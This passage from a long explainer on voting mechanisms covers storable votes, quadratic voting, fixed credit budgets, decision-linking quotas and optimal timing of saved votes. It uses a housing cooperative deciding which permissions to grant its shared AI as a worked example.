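The weight also has a ceiling, above which the bonus vote does worse than majority voting. When intensities are evenly spread, the ceiling is 6 for two decisions and 3 for five, and it approaches 2 as the number of decisions grows. A bonus vote worth ten regular votes on a three-decision ballot would do about 6 percent worse than majority voting.

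The ceiling is lower when people feel strongly about most things, because their top decision then stands out less from the rest. Casella and Gelman put the best weight at one half for an electorate in which nearly 45 percent of voters would call any given issue very important, and at 2 where only about 13 percent would. They suggest that a designer who knows little about voters' feelings choose a low weight, since a small enough bonus vote always brings some gain in this model. But in the cooperative, the minority would lose all three decisions at any weight below one half.

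In a large electorate, the 6 percent is a share of a very small amount. With 10,000 voters, majority voting beats coin tosses by only about 0.006 points per person over the three decisions, because the two sides are nearly equal in both size and average intensity.

Casella and Gelman next make the model more realistic by letting the popularity of each proposal vary unpredictably, so that some votes are lopsided. This strengthens the case for a bonus vote, which now beats majority voting at any weight. A single vote rarely matters in a lopsided contest, but bonus votes add variation that makes an upset a little more likely, which offsets part of the influence that regular votes lose. With three decisions, a weight of 1 and evenly spread intensities, the formula gives an advantage of 12.5 percent. The result depends on popular proposals not also being the ones people feel most strongly about,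 because there would be less reason to help small minorities if they usually felt weakly.

Gains per person are large only if one side cares more than the other. Casella and Gelman consider an electorate split evenly on every proposal, citing a study of more than 800 California ballot propositions that found such splits typical. Majority voting then amounts to a coin toss. If supporters have an average intensity of 0.6 and opponents 0.4, and supporters also cast more of the bonus votes, the proposal almost certainly passes in a large electorate. Total welfare is then a fifth higher than under majority voting. This holds whatever the weight of the bonus votes, and the gain per person doesn't shrink as the population grows.

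The side that cares more on average will usually cast more bonus votes, but not always. Suppose supporters all care a fair amount about a decision, while most opponents are indifferent and a few care intensely. With many decisions on the ballot, most supporters will care more about another decision and spend their bonus votes there, while the intense opponents will spend theirs on this one. Casella and Gelman found such cases in simulations, but only for a narrow range of preferences, and never with just two decisions.

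Casella and Gelman show that their analysis still holds when voters take the same side on every proposal, as the cooperative's residents do, if the proposals are otherwise interchangeable. This result doesn't cover the cooperative, because each group there has its own priority and the proposals are therefore not interchangeable.

### Qualitative voting and ranked votes

The economist Rafael Hortala-Vallve independently developed a similar scheme. In *Strategic agents in voting games* (Hortala-Vallve 2005), each person gets a fixed number of votes to distribute freely over a set list of issues. *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve 2007) explains that people know their views on every issue before voting and cast all their votes at once, so they don't have to guess what will come up later. Nobody has regular votes, and an ordinary majority vote settles ties.

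Casella compared her scheme with majority voting, while Hortala-Vallve compared his with every rule under which people have no reason to misreport their preferences. He proves that none of these rules does better when there are two voters, two issues, and intensities that are equally likely to be high or low. For example, if a union and an employer disagree on two issues but each cares more about a different one, each puts all its votes on its own priority and wins it. The result extends to three voters if high and low intensities are far enough apart. The result depends on voters being unsure of each other's preferences, and Hortala-Vallve warns that voters become more strategic as those preferences become easier to predict.

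In the cooperative, giving each member three free votes would produce the same results as the bonus vote. The majority would win repairs by 180 votes to 0, and the minority would win records by 120 to 0. Nobody would vote on disputes, so the tie rule would give that decision to the majority. But the two schemes differ when the minority is small. A minority of ten would still win records by 30 votes to 0 if the other ninety members put all their votes on repairs. The ninety would lose 90 points and the ten would gain 30. With regular votes and one bonus vote, the ten would lose records by 90 to 20, as they should.

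A third design keeps the regular votes but adds bonus votes of different sizes that people can't combine. Casella and Gelman relate it to a more general mechanism by the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein. On a three-decision ballot, residents would rank the decisions, and their ballots would count as three votes on the first, two on the second and one on the third. These weights happen to match the values of the cooperative's residents, so the vote totals would equal the stakes, and a minority would win the decision on records whenever it had more than 25 members.

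Ranked votes also work better than a single bonus vote on longer ballots. When intensities are evenly spread, their advantage over majority voting is 8 percent with three decisions and 11 percent with five, and it approaches 15 percent as the number of decisions grows. But other patterns of intensity require different weights, which can be awkward numbers. The theory is also much less complete when some decisions arouse stronger feelings than others.

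### When storable votes lower welfare

Small committees with an odd number of members are the best-known exception. In Casella's original scheme, with two meetings and evenly spread intensities, storable votes beat ordinary voting for every committee size except three and five. The problem arises at the last meeting, when everyone casts all their remaining votes. If only one of three members saved a vote, that member has two votes and can tie with the other two combined, forcing a coin toss, without necessarily caring more about the decision. The saver gets their way with probability 7/8 and each of the others with probability 5/8, an average of about 71 percent, compared with 75 percent for each member under ordinary voting.

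Casella and colleagues found a larger loss in 2006 for three voters, three decisions and three extra votes each. They measured surplus above a baseline where unanimous decisions go the right way and a coin flip settles the rest. Storable votes achieved 80.7 percent of the possible surplus, and ordinary votes 85.7 percent. With six voters, storable votes did better, at 86.1 percent against 80.8 percent for ordinary votes, partly because ordinary votes often end in ties when the number of voters is even.

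Storable votes fall short in the three-person case because of how self-interested members use them. If all three agreed to use the cut-points that are best for the group, storable votes would achieve 89.3 percent. Casella's calculations suggest storable votes also do better with more voters, fewer people who have extreme feelings about everything, or a longer series of decisions. If the cooperative left its AI decisions to a board of three that met twice, ordinary voting could well be the better choice.

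In larger groups, a minority can win a decision that it ranks first but values only slightly more than the rest. Total welfare can then fall, although Casella describes minority victories under storable votes as occurring "typically with gains for the community as a whole", because the minority wins only where it cares strongly and the majority does not. Suppose the sixty value repairs, disputes and records at 2.2, 2 and 1.8, and the forty value them at 1.8, 2 and 2.2. The majority has the larger stake in all three decisions, even records, where it leads by 108 points to 88. With a bonus vote of weight 1, the minority would still win records by 80 votes to 60, and total welfare would fall from 360 to 340.

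A weight below one half would prevent this loss, but it would also stop the original minority, which values records at 3, from winning. Residents with these milder preferences rank the decisions in the same order as the original residents and would fill in identical ballots, so no single weight can give the right result in both cases.

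## Quadratic voting: why the price is squared and what a fixed budget does

Unlike a single bonus vote, quadratic voting lets residents with strong priorities fill in different ballots from those with mild ones. The reason for squaring the price is easiest to see in the best-known form of quadratic voting, which uses money and covers only one decision.

### Buying votes on one decision

Each person buys as many votes as they like for or against a proposal, including fractions of a vote, and pays the square of that number in euros. One vote costs 1 euro, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The side with more votes wins.

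Suppose a resident would gain *u* euros if the decision went their way rather than the other way, and believes that each vote raises the chance of this by *p*, the pivot probability. Buying *v* votes brings an expected gain of *puv* and costs *v*². The resident should keep buying until a little more of a vote would cost as much as it brings. At *v* votes, the cost is rising at a rate of 2*v* per vote and the expected gain at a rate of *pu*, so the resident stops when

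2*v* = *pu*, or *v* = *pu*/2

Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. If *p* is the same for everyone, each side's votes add up to *p*/2 times its total stake, and the side with the larger stake wins. Suppose each vote on the records proposal has a 2 percent chance of changing the outcome, and the proposal is worth 10 euros to each of the sixty and 30 euros to each of the forty. A majority member buys 0.1 votes for 1 cent and a minority member buys 0.3 votes for 9 cents, so the minority wins by 12 votes to 6.

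Other prices break this link between votes and intensity. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, consider prices of the form *v* to the power *a*, with *a* greater than 1. The same reasoning gives *v* = (*pu*/*a*)^(1/(*a* − 1)), so a person who cares *r* times as much buys *r*^(1/(*a* − 1)) times as many votes. The table applies this to a group of sixty facing a group of forty, counting what each of the sixty buys as one vote. The forty should win if each of them cares twice as much as each of the sixty, since the total stakes are then 80 to 60, but should lose if each cares only 1.4 times as much, since the stakes are then 56 to 60.

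| Price of *v* votes | Votes for the forty if they care 2 times as much | Votes for the forty if they care 1.4 times as much | Votes for the sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.1 | 40,960 | 1,157 | 60 |
| *v*^1.5 | 160 | 78 | 60 |
| *v*² | 80 | 56 | 60 |
| *v*³ | 57 | 47 | 60 |

The forty win both times with the two lowest powers and lose both times with the cubic price. Only the squared price gives the right winner in both cases. As *a* falls towards 1, a voter with slightly stronger feelings buys vastly more votes, until the voter with the strongest feelings decides everything. As *a* grows very large, everyone buys about one vote, which is ordinary majority voting.

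*An Online Appendix to “Quadratic Voting”* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017) proves that, when everyone has the same *p*, only a quadratic price (any positive multiple of *v*²) picks the side with the larger stake in every electorate. Under any other rising price, people who care, say, twice as much don't always buy exactly twice as many votes. For each such price, there is therefore an electorate with nearly equal stakes on the two sides in which the side with the smaller stake wins, as happens under the cubic price in the table.

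Lalley and Weyl group storable votes with other linear-price schemes, which in their view let the voters with the strongest preferences dictate the outcome. That criticism fits a market where people can spend without limit. Storable votes give everyone the same budget, so no single person can buy a result, although people concentrate their free votes on one decision.

### When voters know that their votes can matter

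The derivation assumed that everyone has the same pivot probability. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) drops that assumption and works out what strategic voters would do. The model has one decision between two options. Each person's value is drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but nobody sees anyone else's value. Values lie in a limited range, from strong opposition to strong support, and any value in that range can occur, including the extremes. Voters try to maximise their expected monetary gain. When the totals are nearly tied, the outcome shifts smoothly from one side to the other instead of flipping at the exact tie. This last assumption mainly simplifies the mathematics, but it could represent a recount that might go either way.

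This model always has an equilibrium, in which pivot probabilities are not exactly equal. How much they differ depends on whether supporters and opponents have equally strong interests on average.

If they do, people buy votes nearly in proportion to their values, because their probabilities of being pivotal are nearly equal. The number of votes each person buys shrinks with the fourth root of the number of voters, so people in an electorate sixteen times as large each buy half as many. With 10,000 voters and values spread evenly from −1 to 1, the formula predicts that the people who care most each buy about 0.06 votes and pay less than half a cent in total, if the values are in euros.

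In the lopsided case, supporters have the larger total stake. Say the most extreme opponent would gain 100 euros by defeating the proposal, which is what ten votes cost. If the supporters' lead were well below ten votes, many opponents could profit by overturning the result alone. If it were well above ten, no opponent would find that worthwhile, so close results would almost never happen and supporters would have no reason to pay for votes. The lead therefore settles near ten votes, whether there are a thousand voters or a million.

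Almost everyone in such an electorate buys a tiny fraction of a vote, in proportion to their value. An opponent at the very end of the range may instead buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. The simple argument fails because this person is far more likely to be pivotal than everyone else. But only a very narrow band of values makes such a purchase worthwhile. Each of the *N* voters has a chance proportional to 1/*N*² of falling into that band, so the chance that the electorate contains even one such extremist is proportional to 1/*N*.

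In both cases, the expected welfare loss approaches zero as the electorate grows. Lalley and Weyl report elsewhere that the loss generally falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so doubling the number of voters would halve it.

A shared AI's large number of users fits the theorem well, but the theorem also assumes that their values are independent, which may not be true. An alarming incident could turn thousands of users against the same permission overnight, and the theorem doesn't cover values that move together. The use of money is a bigger obstacle, because a resident who can easily spare 100 euros would buy more votes than a neighbour who can't, even if they cared equally about the outcome.

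### An older scheme with points instead of money

Lalley and Weyl trace quadratic prices for collective decisions back to a 1977 proposal by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard. In *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited* (1980), Hylland and Zeckhauser gave each person a fixed budget of "influence points", rather than money, to spread over several public goods. They objected to charging money for votes because they thought taxes in a democracy should not depend on how people vote, and because such charges would mean giving up the secret ballot.

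Their scheme chooses quantities. The cooperative might use it to set the AI's monthly repair allowance and the number of months it keeps messages:

1. The organiser announces a tentative pair of numbers.
2. Each resident divides their points between the two and asks for each number to go up or down. The size of each request is the square root of the points spent on it.
3. The organiser adds up the requests and adjusts the numbers.
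4. The process stops when the requests for more and for less cancel out.

A linear price fails here too, because someone far from their preferred result would spend all their points on the quantity they most wanted to change, and the organiser would learn nothing about the others. Hylland and Zeckhauser show that the square root is essentially the only rule that makes people's requests proportional to what a change is worth to them. When the requests cancel out, no other result would be better for one person without being worse for another.

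In their numerical example, three people with equal budgets choose two quantities, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal. The ideals are (1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 1). The average is (4, 4), but the process ends at about (2.9, 2.9) because everyone pushes equally hard, no matter how far the result is from their ideal. The two people whose ideals include a 10 therefore get no extra influence from being farther away. With only one quantity to settle, everyone would push it up or down with full force, and the result would be the median.

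Hylland and Zeckhauser point out that even when everyone gets the same number of points, the outcome can depend on the units of measurement, such as whether the cooperative counts storage in weeks or months. They conclude that equal points mean equal influence only in the loose sense that whoever hands out the points does not know people's preferences.

The proof applies when the result is a quantity, which every vote moves a little. It doesn't carry over to yes-or-no decisions, where almost no vote changes the result and people have to guess where theirs might matter.

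### Credits for several yes-or-no decisions

Posner and Weyl suggested in 2015 that an artificial currency could replace money in quadratic voting. Each person gets *B* credits to spend over *K* decisions, and the votes they cast on a decision still cost the square of their number.

A voter no longer compares votes with money, because credits are worth nothing outside the vote. The comparison is between decisions. If the voter has intensities *u*₁ to *u*_K and believes that every vote on every decision has the same pivot probability *p*, the problem is to choose the votes that

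maximise *p*(*u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*_K*v*_K), with *v*₁² + … + *v*_K² = *B*

At the best division, one more credit must bring the same gain wherever the voter spends it. On decision *k*, a little more of a vote brings *pu*_k per vote and costs 2*v*_k credits per vote, so *pu*_k/(2*v*_k) must be the same for every decision. The votes are therefore proportional to the intensities. Scaling them to use up the whole budget gives

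*v*_k = *u*_k × √*B* / √(*u*₁² + … + *u*_K²)

Casella and Sanchez published this derivation in 2019 for a budget of 1, using a model Weyl suggested to them. The pivot probability drops out if voters think it is the same for every decision, so they don't need to know it. If they expect some decisions to be closer than others, they should replace *u*_k with *p*_k*u*_k, which shifts votes towards the closer decisions.

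Multiplying all of a person's intensities by the same number also leaves the formula unchanged. Credits, like any fixed budget, therefore show a person's priorities but not whether the person cares more overall than others. In the money version, someone whose intensities were all ten times as large would buy ten times as many votes.

### The cooperative with 14 credits each

Suppose every resident gets 14 credits. A majority member values repairs, disputes and records at 3, 2 and 1. The squares of these values add to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, the same as the budget, so the two square roots in the formula cancel and the best votes are 3, 2 and 1. Leaving out the factor *p*, this ballot is worth 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 14. Putting all 14 credits on repairs would buy 3.74 votes, worth 11.2, and an even split would buy 2.16 votes on each decision, worth 13.0 in total. Minority members cast 1, 2 and 3 votes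 for the same reason.

| Decision | Majority's votes | Minority's votes | Winner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairs | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Majority | 180 |
| 2. Disputes | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 2 = 80 | Majority | 120 |
| 3. Records | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 | Minority | 120 |

The vote totals equal the stakes, so the minority wins the records decision by 120 to 60, and total welfare reaches its maximum of 420. A minority of *m* members wins that decision if 3*m* > 100 − *m*, which happens when it includes more than a quarter of the residents. This is also when it has the larger stake. With one bonus vote of regular weight, it would need more than a third. A minority of ten, which could win records if all votes were free and cost the same, would lose here by 90 to 30.

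Quadratic voting can also handle the milder preferences for which the bonus vote failed. If the sixty value the decisions at 2.2, 2 and 1.8 and the forty at 1.8, 2 and 2.2, each majority member casts about 2.37, 2.15 and 1.94 votes, and each minority member casts the same numbers in reverse order. The majority now wins the vote on records by 116 to 95, as it should.

That result depends on fractional votes. If residents could cast only whole votes, the best ballot for a mild majority member with 14 credits would again be 3, 2 and 1, which is worth 12.4, compared with 12 for two votes on each decision. The minority would then win the decision on records by 120 to 60, and total welfare would fall to 340, as it did with the bonus vote. Fractional votes or a much larger budget would prevent this, but Casella and Sanchez warn that people find it hard to choose among many options.

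### When the largest stake still loses

The totals matched the stakes partly because each resident's squared values add up to 14. Casella and Sanchez note that votes lead to the efficient result if this sum is similar for everyone, or if welfare is measured on a scale that makes it equal. Similar sums are more likely when there are many issues. The example so far has used a different scale, on which each person's unsquared values add up to 6.

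The two scales give different results for people with one overriding concern. Suppose seventy residents value all three decisions at 2, while thirty value records at 6 and the other two at 0. Everyone's values add up to 6, and the thirty have the larger stake in records, 180 points to 140. But with 14 credits, each of the thirty can buy only 3.74 votes on records, while each of the seventy splits the same budget evenly and casts 2.16 votes on every decision. The thirty lose by 151 votes to 112. They would need 37 of the 100 residents to win, although 26 would be enough to have the larger stake. The squared price therefore works against small groups with one vital interest, such as blind users who depend on a single accessibility feature.

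Some designers might want to add one regular vote on each decision to the credits, as storable votes do. Casella and Sanchez argue that, with a constant pivot probability, this changes neither how people spend their budgets nor how efficient the scheme is. In the cooperative, people would still spend their budgets the same way, but the scheme would be less efficient. Each side's total on records would become its stake plus its number of members, so the minority would need more than a third of the residents to win, instead of more than a quarter. Thirty minority members would lose by 140 to 120 despite having the larger stake.

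### What is proved for fixed budgets

Lalley and Weyl's theorem about large electorates doesn't extend to credits. When people buy votes with money, those with weak feelings buy few because money has other uses, but credits can only be spent on votes. On a ballot with one yes-or-no decision, everyone would spend the whole budget *B* and cast √*B* votes, with the same result as majority voting. Credits can show how strongly voters feel only if voters have to divide them among several decisions, and the value of a credit to a voter then depends on how everyone else is voting on all of those decisions.

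In their shorter paper, Lalley and Weyl avoid this problem by assuming that unspent credits keep their value for future votes. They suppose that voters have a large stock of credits and face so many minor decisions that spending on one hardly affects what they can do later. They also assume that society considers the initial distribution of credits fair. A three-decision ballot with 14 credits doesn't meet these conditions.

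Casella and Sanchez wrote in 2019 that nobody had analysed the equilibrium of quadratic voting over several elections, and they expected such an analysis to be complex. Their own formula rests on the belief that every additional vote has the same effect. This isn't generally true in equilibrium, but they thought the differences might be too subtle for voters to notice.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition, but its "issues" are rival outcomes of one election. Each person has *B* credits and casts whole numbers of votes for or against each outcome, and the squares of those numbers can add up to no more than *B*. The outcome with the highest net total wins, with ties settled by a random draw. The cooperative could use this scheme to choose between keeping messages for no time, for a month or forever. A resident with 14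 credits could use them all by casting 3 votes for no storage, 1 for a month and 2 against forever. A series of yes-or-no decisions differs because each has its own winner, so the minority can lose the vote on repairs and still win the one on records.

The cooperative could turn its three proposals into a single election by listing every combination of yes and no as an outcome. Residents could then vote against a particular combination, such as an AI that both settles quarrels and keeps records. But three proposals produce eight combinations, and ten would produce 1,024.

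Georgescu and colleagues prove several properties of their scheme. An option that at least half the voters rank first can lose. If several separate electorates choose the same option, pooling their ballots produces the same winner. Adding a losing near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner, and adding an irrelevant option doesn't reverse the order of two others. But a voter sometimes does better by giving more votes to another option than to their true favourite.

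The results about added options assume that people leave their votes on the existing options unchanged. A fixed budget makes this hard, because anyone who has spent all their credits must withdraw some to vote on a new option. Suppose 51 residents each put all 14 of their credits on option A and 49 each put all of theirs on option B, so that A wins by 191 votes to 183. If a near-copy of A is added and A's supporters split their credits evenly between the two, each version gets 135 votes and B wins.

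Georgescu and colleagues also argue that the efficiency results for the money version should carry over to fixed budgets in large groups, because each person's payments become so small that even a low budget would cover them. This shows that people would have enough credits for the votes they would have bought with money, but not that they would stop there when leftover credits are worthless. On a ballot with a single yes-or-no decision, for example, they would buy more.

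Their main result on computation is that a program can check in a reasonable time whether a set of ballots is an equilibrium. This check would be of little use to the cooperative, because ballots that lead to different levels of welfare can pass it. The ballots that give total welfare of 420 are an equilibrium, since the margins on the three decisions are 140, 40 and 60 votes, far more than one resident can shift. If all residents instead split their credits evenly, the majority would win each decision by about 43 votes, which no resident could change alone either. Those ballots would also be an equilibrium, but welfare would be 360.

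No later work found so far supplies the missing theory for a series of yes-or-no decisions. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the money version to one choice among many options. People pay to vote for or against each option. The organiser shares each payment among the others and draws the winner by a lottery that heavily favours the option with the most net votes. In every equilibrium where people with the same preferences follow the same strategy, the chance of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches 1 and individual payments approach zero as the group grows. The guarantee doesn't cover small groups, correlated preferences or voters who collude. The scheme also assumes that people are neutral about financial risk and that wealth makes no difference, so Eguia and colleagues don't recommend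 it as the main way for democracies to settle ideological questions. They mention storable votes as a possible alternative for those questions.

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) comes closer to the fixed-budget problem by giving conditions for the best way to divide a fixed stake over several proposals when the voter knows how everyone else has divided theirs. Each further vote on a proposal has less effect than the one before, so the best votes are generally not proportional to intensity of preference. The result does not cover the case where everyone chooses at once.

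## Setting and renewing budgets over a long series

The cooperative reached the highest total welfare under both schemes because its residents knew about all three proposals before they spent anything. When an AI stays in use for years, residents often won't know which proposals are coming. Suppose each resident has one bonus vote and expects only two proposals this year, first repairs and then disputes. The sixty spend their bonus votes on repairs, and the forty save theirs for disputes, which they win by 80 votes to 60. The supplier then releases a memory feature, and the records proposal comes up when nobody has a bonus vote left. It passes by 60 to 40. Total welfare is 180 + 80 + 60 = 320, which is less than the 360 under majority voting, because the forty spent their bonus votes on disputes instead of records.

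Quadratic voting fails in the same way. If each resident divides 14 credits between repairs and disputes alone, each majority member casts 2.08 votes on disputes and each minority member casts 3.35, so the minority wins by 134 to 125. Nobody has credits left for records, and if an ordinary majority vote settles that decision, total welfare is again 320.

Besides the risk of running out too early, some people will hoard votes for an emergency that never comes, and others will rush to use theirs before they expire. People also move in with no saved votes, or move out with some unused.

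### When to spend a saved vote

The exact cut-points in Casella's scheme depend on how many votes everyone else holds. A simpler problem shows how saving works. A voter has one bonus vote and faces a known number of decisions, one at a time, learning how much each matters only when it arrives. That intensity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bonus vote has the same chance of changing the outcome of every decision, and is worth nothing if unused when the series ends.

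At the last decision, the voter should spend the vote whatever the intensity, which will be 0.5 on average. At the second-to-last decision, saving the vote is therefore worth 0.5, so the voter should spend it only if the current intensity is above 0.5.

Now let V(*t*) be the average intensity at which a good saver will spend the vote when *t* decisions remain. If there is one more decision before those *t*, its intensity is below V(*t*) with probability V(*t*), and the voter then keeps the vote, which is worth V(*t*). Otherwise the voter spends it, at an average intensity of (1 + V(*t*))/2. Adding the two cases gives

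V(*t* + 1) = V(*t*)² + (1 − V(*t*)) × (1 + V(*t*))/2 = (1 + V(*t*)²)/2, with V(1) = 0.5

V(*t*) is also the threshold for spending the vote when *t* decisions are still to come.

| Decisions still to come | Spend the vote now if intensity exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.742 |
| 9 | 0.850 |
| 20 | 0.920 |

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) traces the first such problem to Arthur Cayley, who asked when to stop drawing lottery tickets from an urn. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* cites Moser's 1956 result that, for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold approaches 1 − 2/*n* when *n* decisions remain. Someone with 100 decisions ahead should therefore hold out for one in roughly the top 2 percent.

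Over five decisions, a voter who saves well uses the vote at an average intensity of 0.775, while one who always uses it on the first decision averages 0.5. If all five decisions were on one ballot, the voter could pick the most important and average 0.833. Batching decisions is therefore worth some delay when nothing urgent is waiting.

Impatience lowers the threshold, which is the intensity above which a member should vote. In Casella's example with two members and two meetings, the threshold equals the average intensity multiplied by how much a member values the next meeting relative to this one. With an average intensity of 0.5, a member who values the next meeting at 80 percent of this one should vote at any intensity above 0.4.

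### Misjudging how many decisions remain

Suppose a voter expects ten decisions but the series ends after five. The voter starts with a threshold of 0.850 and has lowered it only to 0.775 by the fifth decision, so the voter has a 36 percent chance of never using the vote. If an unused vote counts as zero, the average intensity at which the vote is spent is 0.581, compared with 0.775 if the voter had planned for five decisions.

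Underestimating the length of this series does less than half as much harm as overestimating it. A voter who expects five decisions when ten are coming will use the vote within the first five, on a decision worth 0.775 on average, when the best possible average was 0.861.

Misjudging the length of the series can also cause a rush of votes at the end. If everyone correctly plans for five decisions, only 16 percent of voters still have their vote at the last one. If everyone expects ten and learns just before the fifth that it is the last, 47 percent still have theirs, and all of them will use it, however little they care about the decision.

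Often nobody knows when the series will end, because the supplier may withdraw the AI or the cooperative may switch to another. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance after every decision that it was the last. On average, four more decisions will follow, but the threshold is much lower than the 0.742 that applies when exactly four are certain to follow. Someone who saves a vote now has only an 80 percent chance of being able to use it later, so the threshold *T* must satisfy *T* = 0.8 × (1 + *T*²)/2, which gives *T* = 0.5. A designer who can promise a fixed number of decisions therefore gives people good reason to wait for the ones they care about most.

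Small errors need not ruin the scheme if members know its length. In Casella's two-member example, a member who gives both meetings equal weight can use any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 and still do better than under ordinary voting, whatever threshold the other member uses. This result doesn't cover a decision nobody expected, like the one on records.

### A quota on strong feelings

A designer could limit how often people may claim to care about a decision, instead of limiting their votes. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove that such a quota can work almost perfectly when many decisions are linked.

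Their voting example has two people and a yes-or-no decision. Each person is equally likely to be for or against, and equally likely to value the result at 1 or 2. If the rule favoured whoever reported a 2, both would always report a 2, so the best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree. They disagree half the time, and in half of those cases one cares more than the other. The coin toss then goes against the person who cares more half the time, so the result is wrong in one decision in eight.

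When 100 such decisions are linked, each person reports a value for every decision but must use each of the four possible reports (for or against, at 1 or 2) exactly 25 times. Each decision goes to the side with the larger total of reported values.

A person can no longer report a 2 on every decision. They could still swap two reports, giving a 2 to a decision they value at 1 and a 1 to a decision they value at 2, but this would only make them more likely to win the one they value less. This holds as long as they have no reason to expect the other person to report differently on the two decisions.

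The quota forces some false reports, because a person's true values for 100 decisions will rarely fall into four groups of exactly 25. On average, about 7 of each person's 100 reports would have to be false. With 10,000 decisions, about 70 would be false, or less than 1 percent. As the number of linked decisions grows, the share of forced false reports shrinks towards zero, and the results approach those of a rule based on everyone's true values.

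Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for any number of people and any target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected payoff without lowering someone else's. People who report as truthfully as the quota allows are guaranteed close to their target payoff whatever the others do, and the most that any coalition can gain by deviating shrinks to zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened a bound on the number of lies, but the theorem still holds.

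The quota has to match how often each person really feels strongly, which a designer would struggle to know in advance. If a resident with a disability cares intensely about half of all decisions and the standard quota allows for a quarter, they will be unable to express much of what matters to them. Personal quotas would give everyone a reason to argue for a generous one.

The theorem also requires that people's values be statistically independent, but all sixty of the cooperative's residents care most about repairs. And it assumes that people hand in all their reports at once. If decisions arrived one by one, a resident with a single "2" left would have to decide whether to save it, like someone with a single bonus vote.

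### Credits for a shared resource

Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, design a credit scheme that doesn't require the designer to know how people's values are distributed. The scheme also allows any correlation between different people's values, which suits a group with shared priorities. Their motivating case is a telescope whose data several research groups can use at once.

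Suppose the cooperative's AI can run a large analysis of the building on at most 20 of the next 100 days, and many residents can use the results. The scheme would work as follows:

1. An analysis costs 100 credits. Twenty analyses therefore cost 2,000, and each of the 100 residents starts with 20 credits.
2. Every day, residents report how much they value that day's analysis, up to the number of credits they have left.
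3. A pricing rule decides whether to run the analysis, who can see the results and what each of those people pays. The payments must cover the 100 credits.
4. The system deducts the payments and moves on to the next day.

Since each analysis removes at least 100 credits, the AI can never run more than 20.

Under the simplest pricing rule, the analysis goes ahead if the reports add up to at least 100 credits. Everyone then gets access and pays in proportion to their report. If forty residents report 2 credits each and sixty report half a credit each, the total is 110, so the analysis goes ahead. Each of the forty pays 1.82 credits and each of the sixty pays 0.45.

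Unlike money, leftover credits are worthless, so residents should divide all their values by the same number before reporting them. They should choose the number that makes their credits run out just as the series ends. Onyeze and colleagues call this a pacing strategy and expect software agents to find the right divisor.

People can cheat under the proportional rule by reporting little on days when they expect others to report a lot. The results for that rule therefore assume that residents can choose only their divisor. Other pricing rules make honest bidding the best policy, but they may deny some people access even though including them would cost nothing extra.

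Onyeze and colleagues test whether an allocation is in the "core", meaning that no group could use its own share of the credits to make all its members better off. The forty, for example, hold 40 percent of the credits, enough for 8 analyses. With the proportional rule and well-paced spending, the outcome is very likely to be close to the core when the series is long.

The guarantee is much weaker under the honest pricing rules. It excludes only alternatives that would give every member of a group more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times what they get now, plus a margin that shrinks as the series lengthens. Here *n* is the number of people, so the factor is about 5.2 for 100 residents and 9.8 for 10,000 users. Onyeze and colleagues prove that no honest pricing rule meeting some mild conditions can guarantee a smaller factor for this type of scheme.

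These guarantees also depend on everyone's credits lasting until the end. If the others bid aggressively and run out early, a careful resident has no one left to share the cost, and may do better by spending fast too. Onyeze and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which nobody runs out early, but they don't show that people will reach it.

The scheme suits decisions about how to use an AI's limited capacity, but not standing rules, because it assumes that nobody is harmed when a proposal passes and that the organiser can exclude individuals. The forty want to stop the records proposal altogether, and the cooperative can't exempt one person from a building-wide rule. The number of days must also be set in advance.

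Artificial currencies have been used in practice. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, mention business schools where students bid points for courses, and the charity Feeding America, whose food banks bid "shares" for truckloads of donated food. They also point out that the allowance doesn't grow when a person's needs turn out to be unusually high, a weakness that matters over a long series. A resident who falls ill and suddenly depends on the AI for everything still has the same number of credits.

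Queues and long forms waste everyone's time, but they can reveal such needs because people with more at stake will put up with more trouble. When each good goes to only one person, Cai and colleagues prove that the better of two mechanisms, one using credits and the other using hurdles like these, always achieves at least 1/3.8 of the best possible net benefit. Credits alone can achieve almost none of that benefit when high values are rare.

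### Expiry, refills, caps and decay

A designer has to choose how people receive votes and how long they can keep them. The table compares five rules for a series in which each decision brings, or could bring, one new bonus vote.

| Rule | Largest stock one person can hold | When saving loses its value | Position of a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes for every five decisions, then expiry | 5 | As the deadline approaches | Can receive one vote for each decision left |
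| One new vote per decision, no expiry | No limit | Only when the person leaves or the series ends | Never catches up with someone who never spends |
| One new vote per decision, cap of three | 3 | When the balance is full | Can reach the cap after three decisions |
| One new vote per decision, savings lose 20 percent each time | Just under 5 | Gradually, from the start | Can reach two thirds of the limit after five decisions |
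| Fixed total, only winners pay | Limited by the total | Only when the person leaves or the series ends | Receives a share of every payment |

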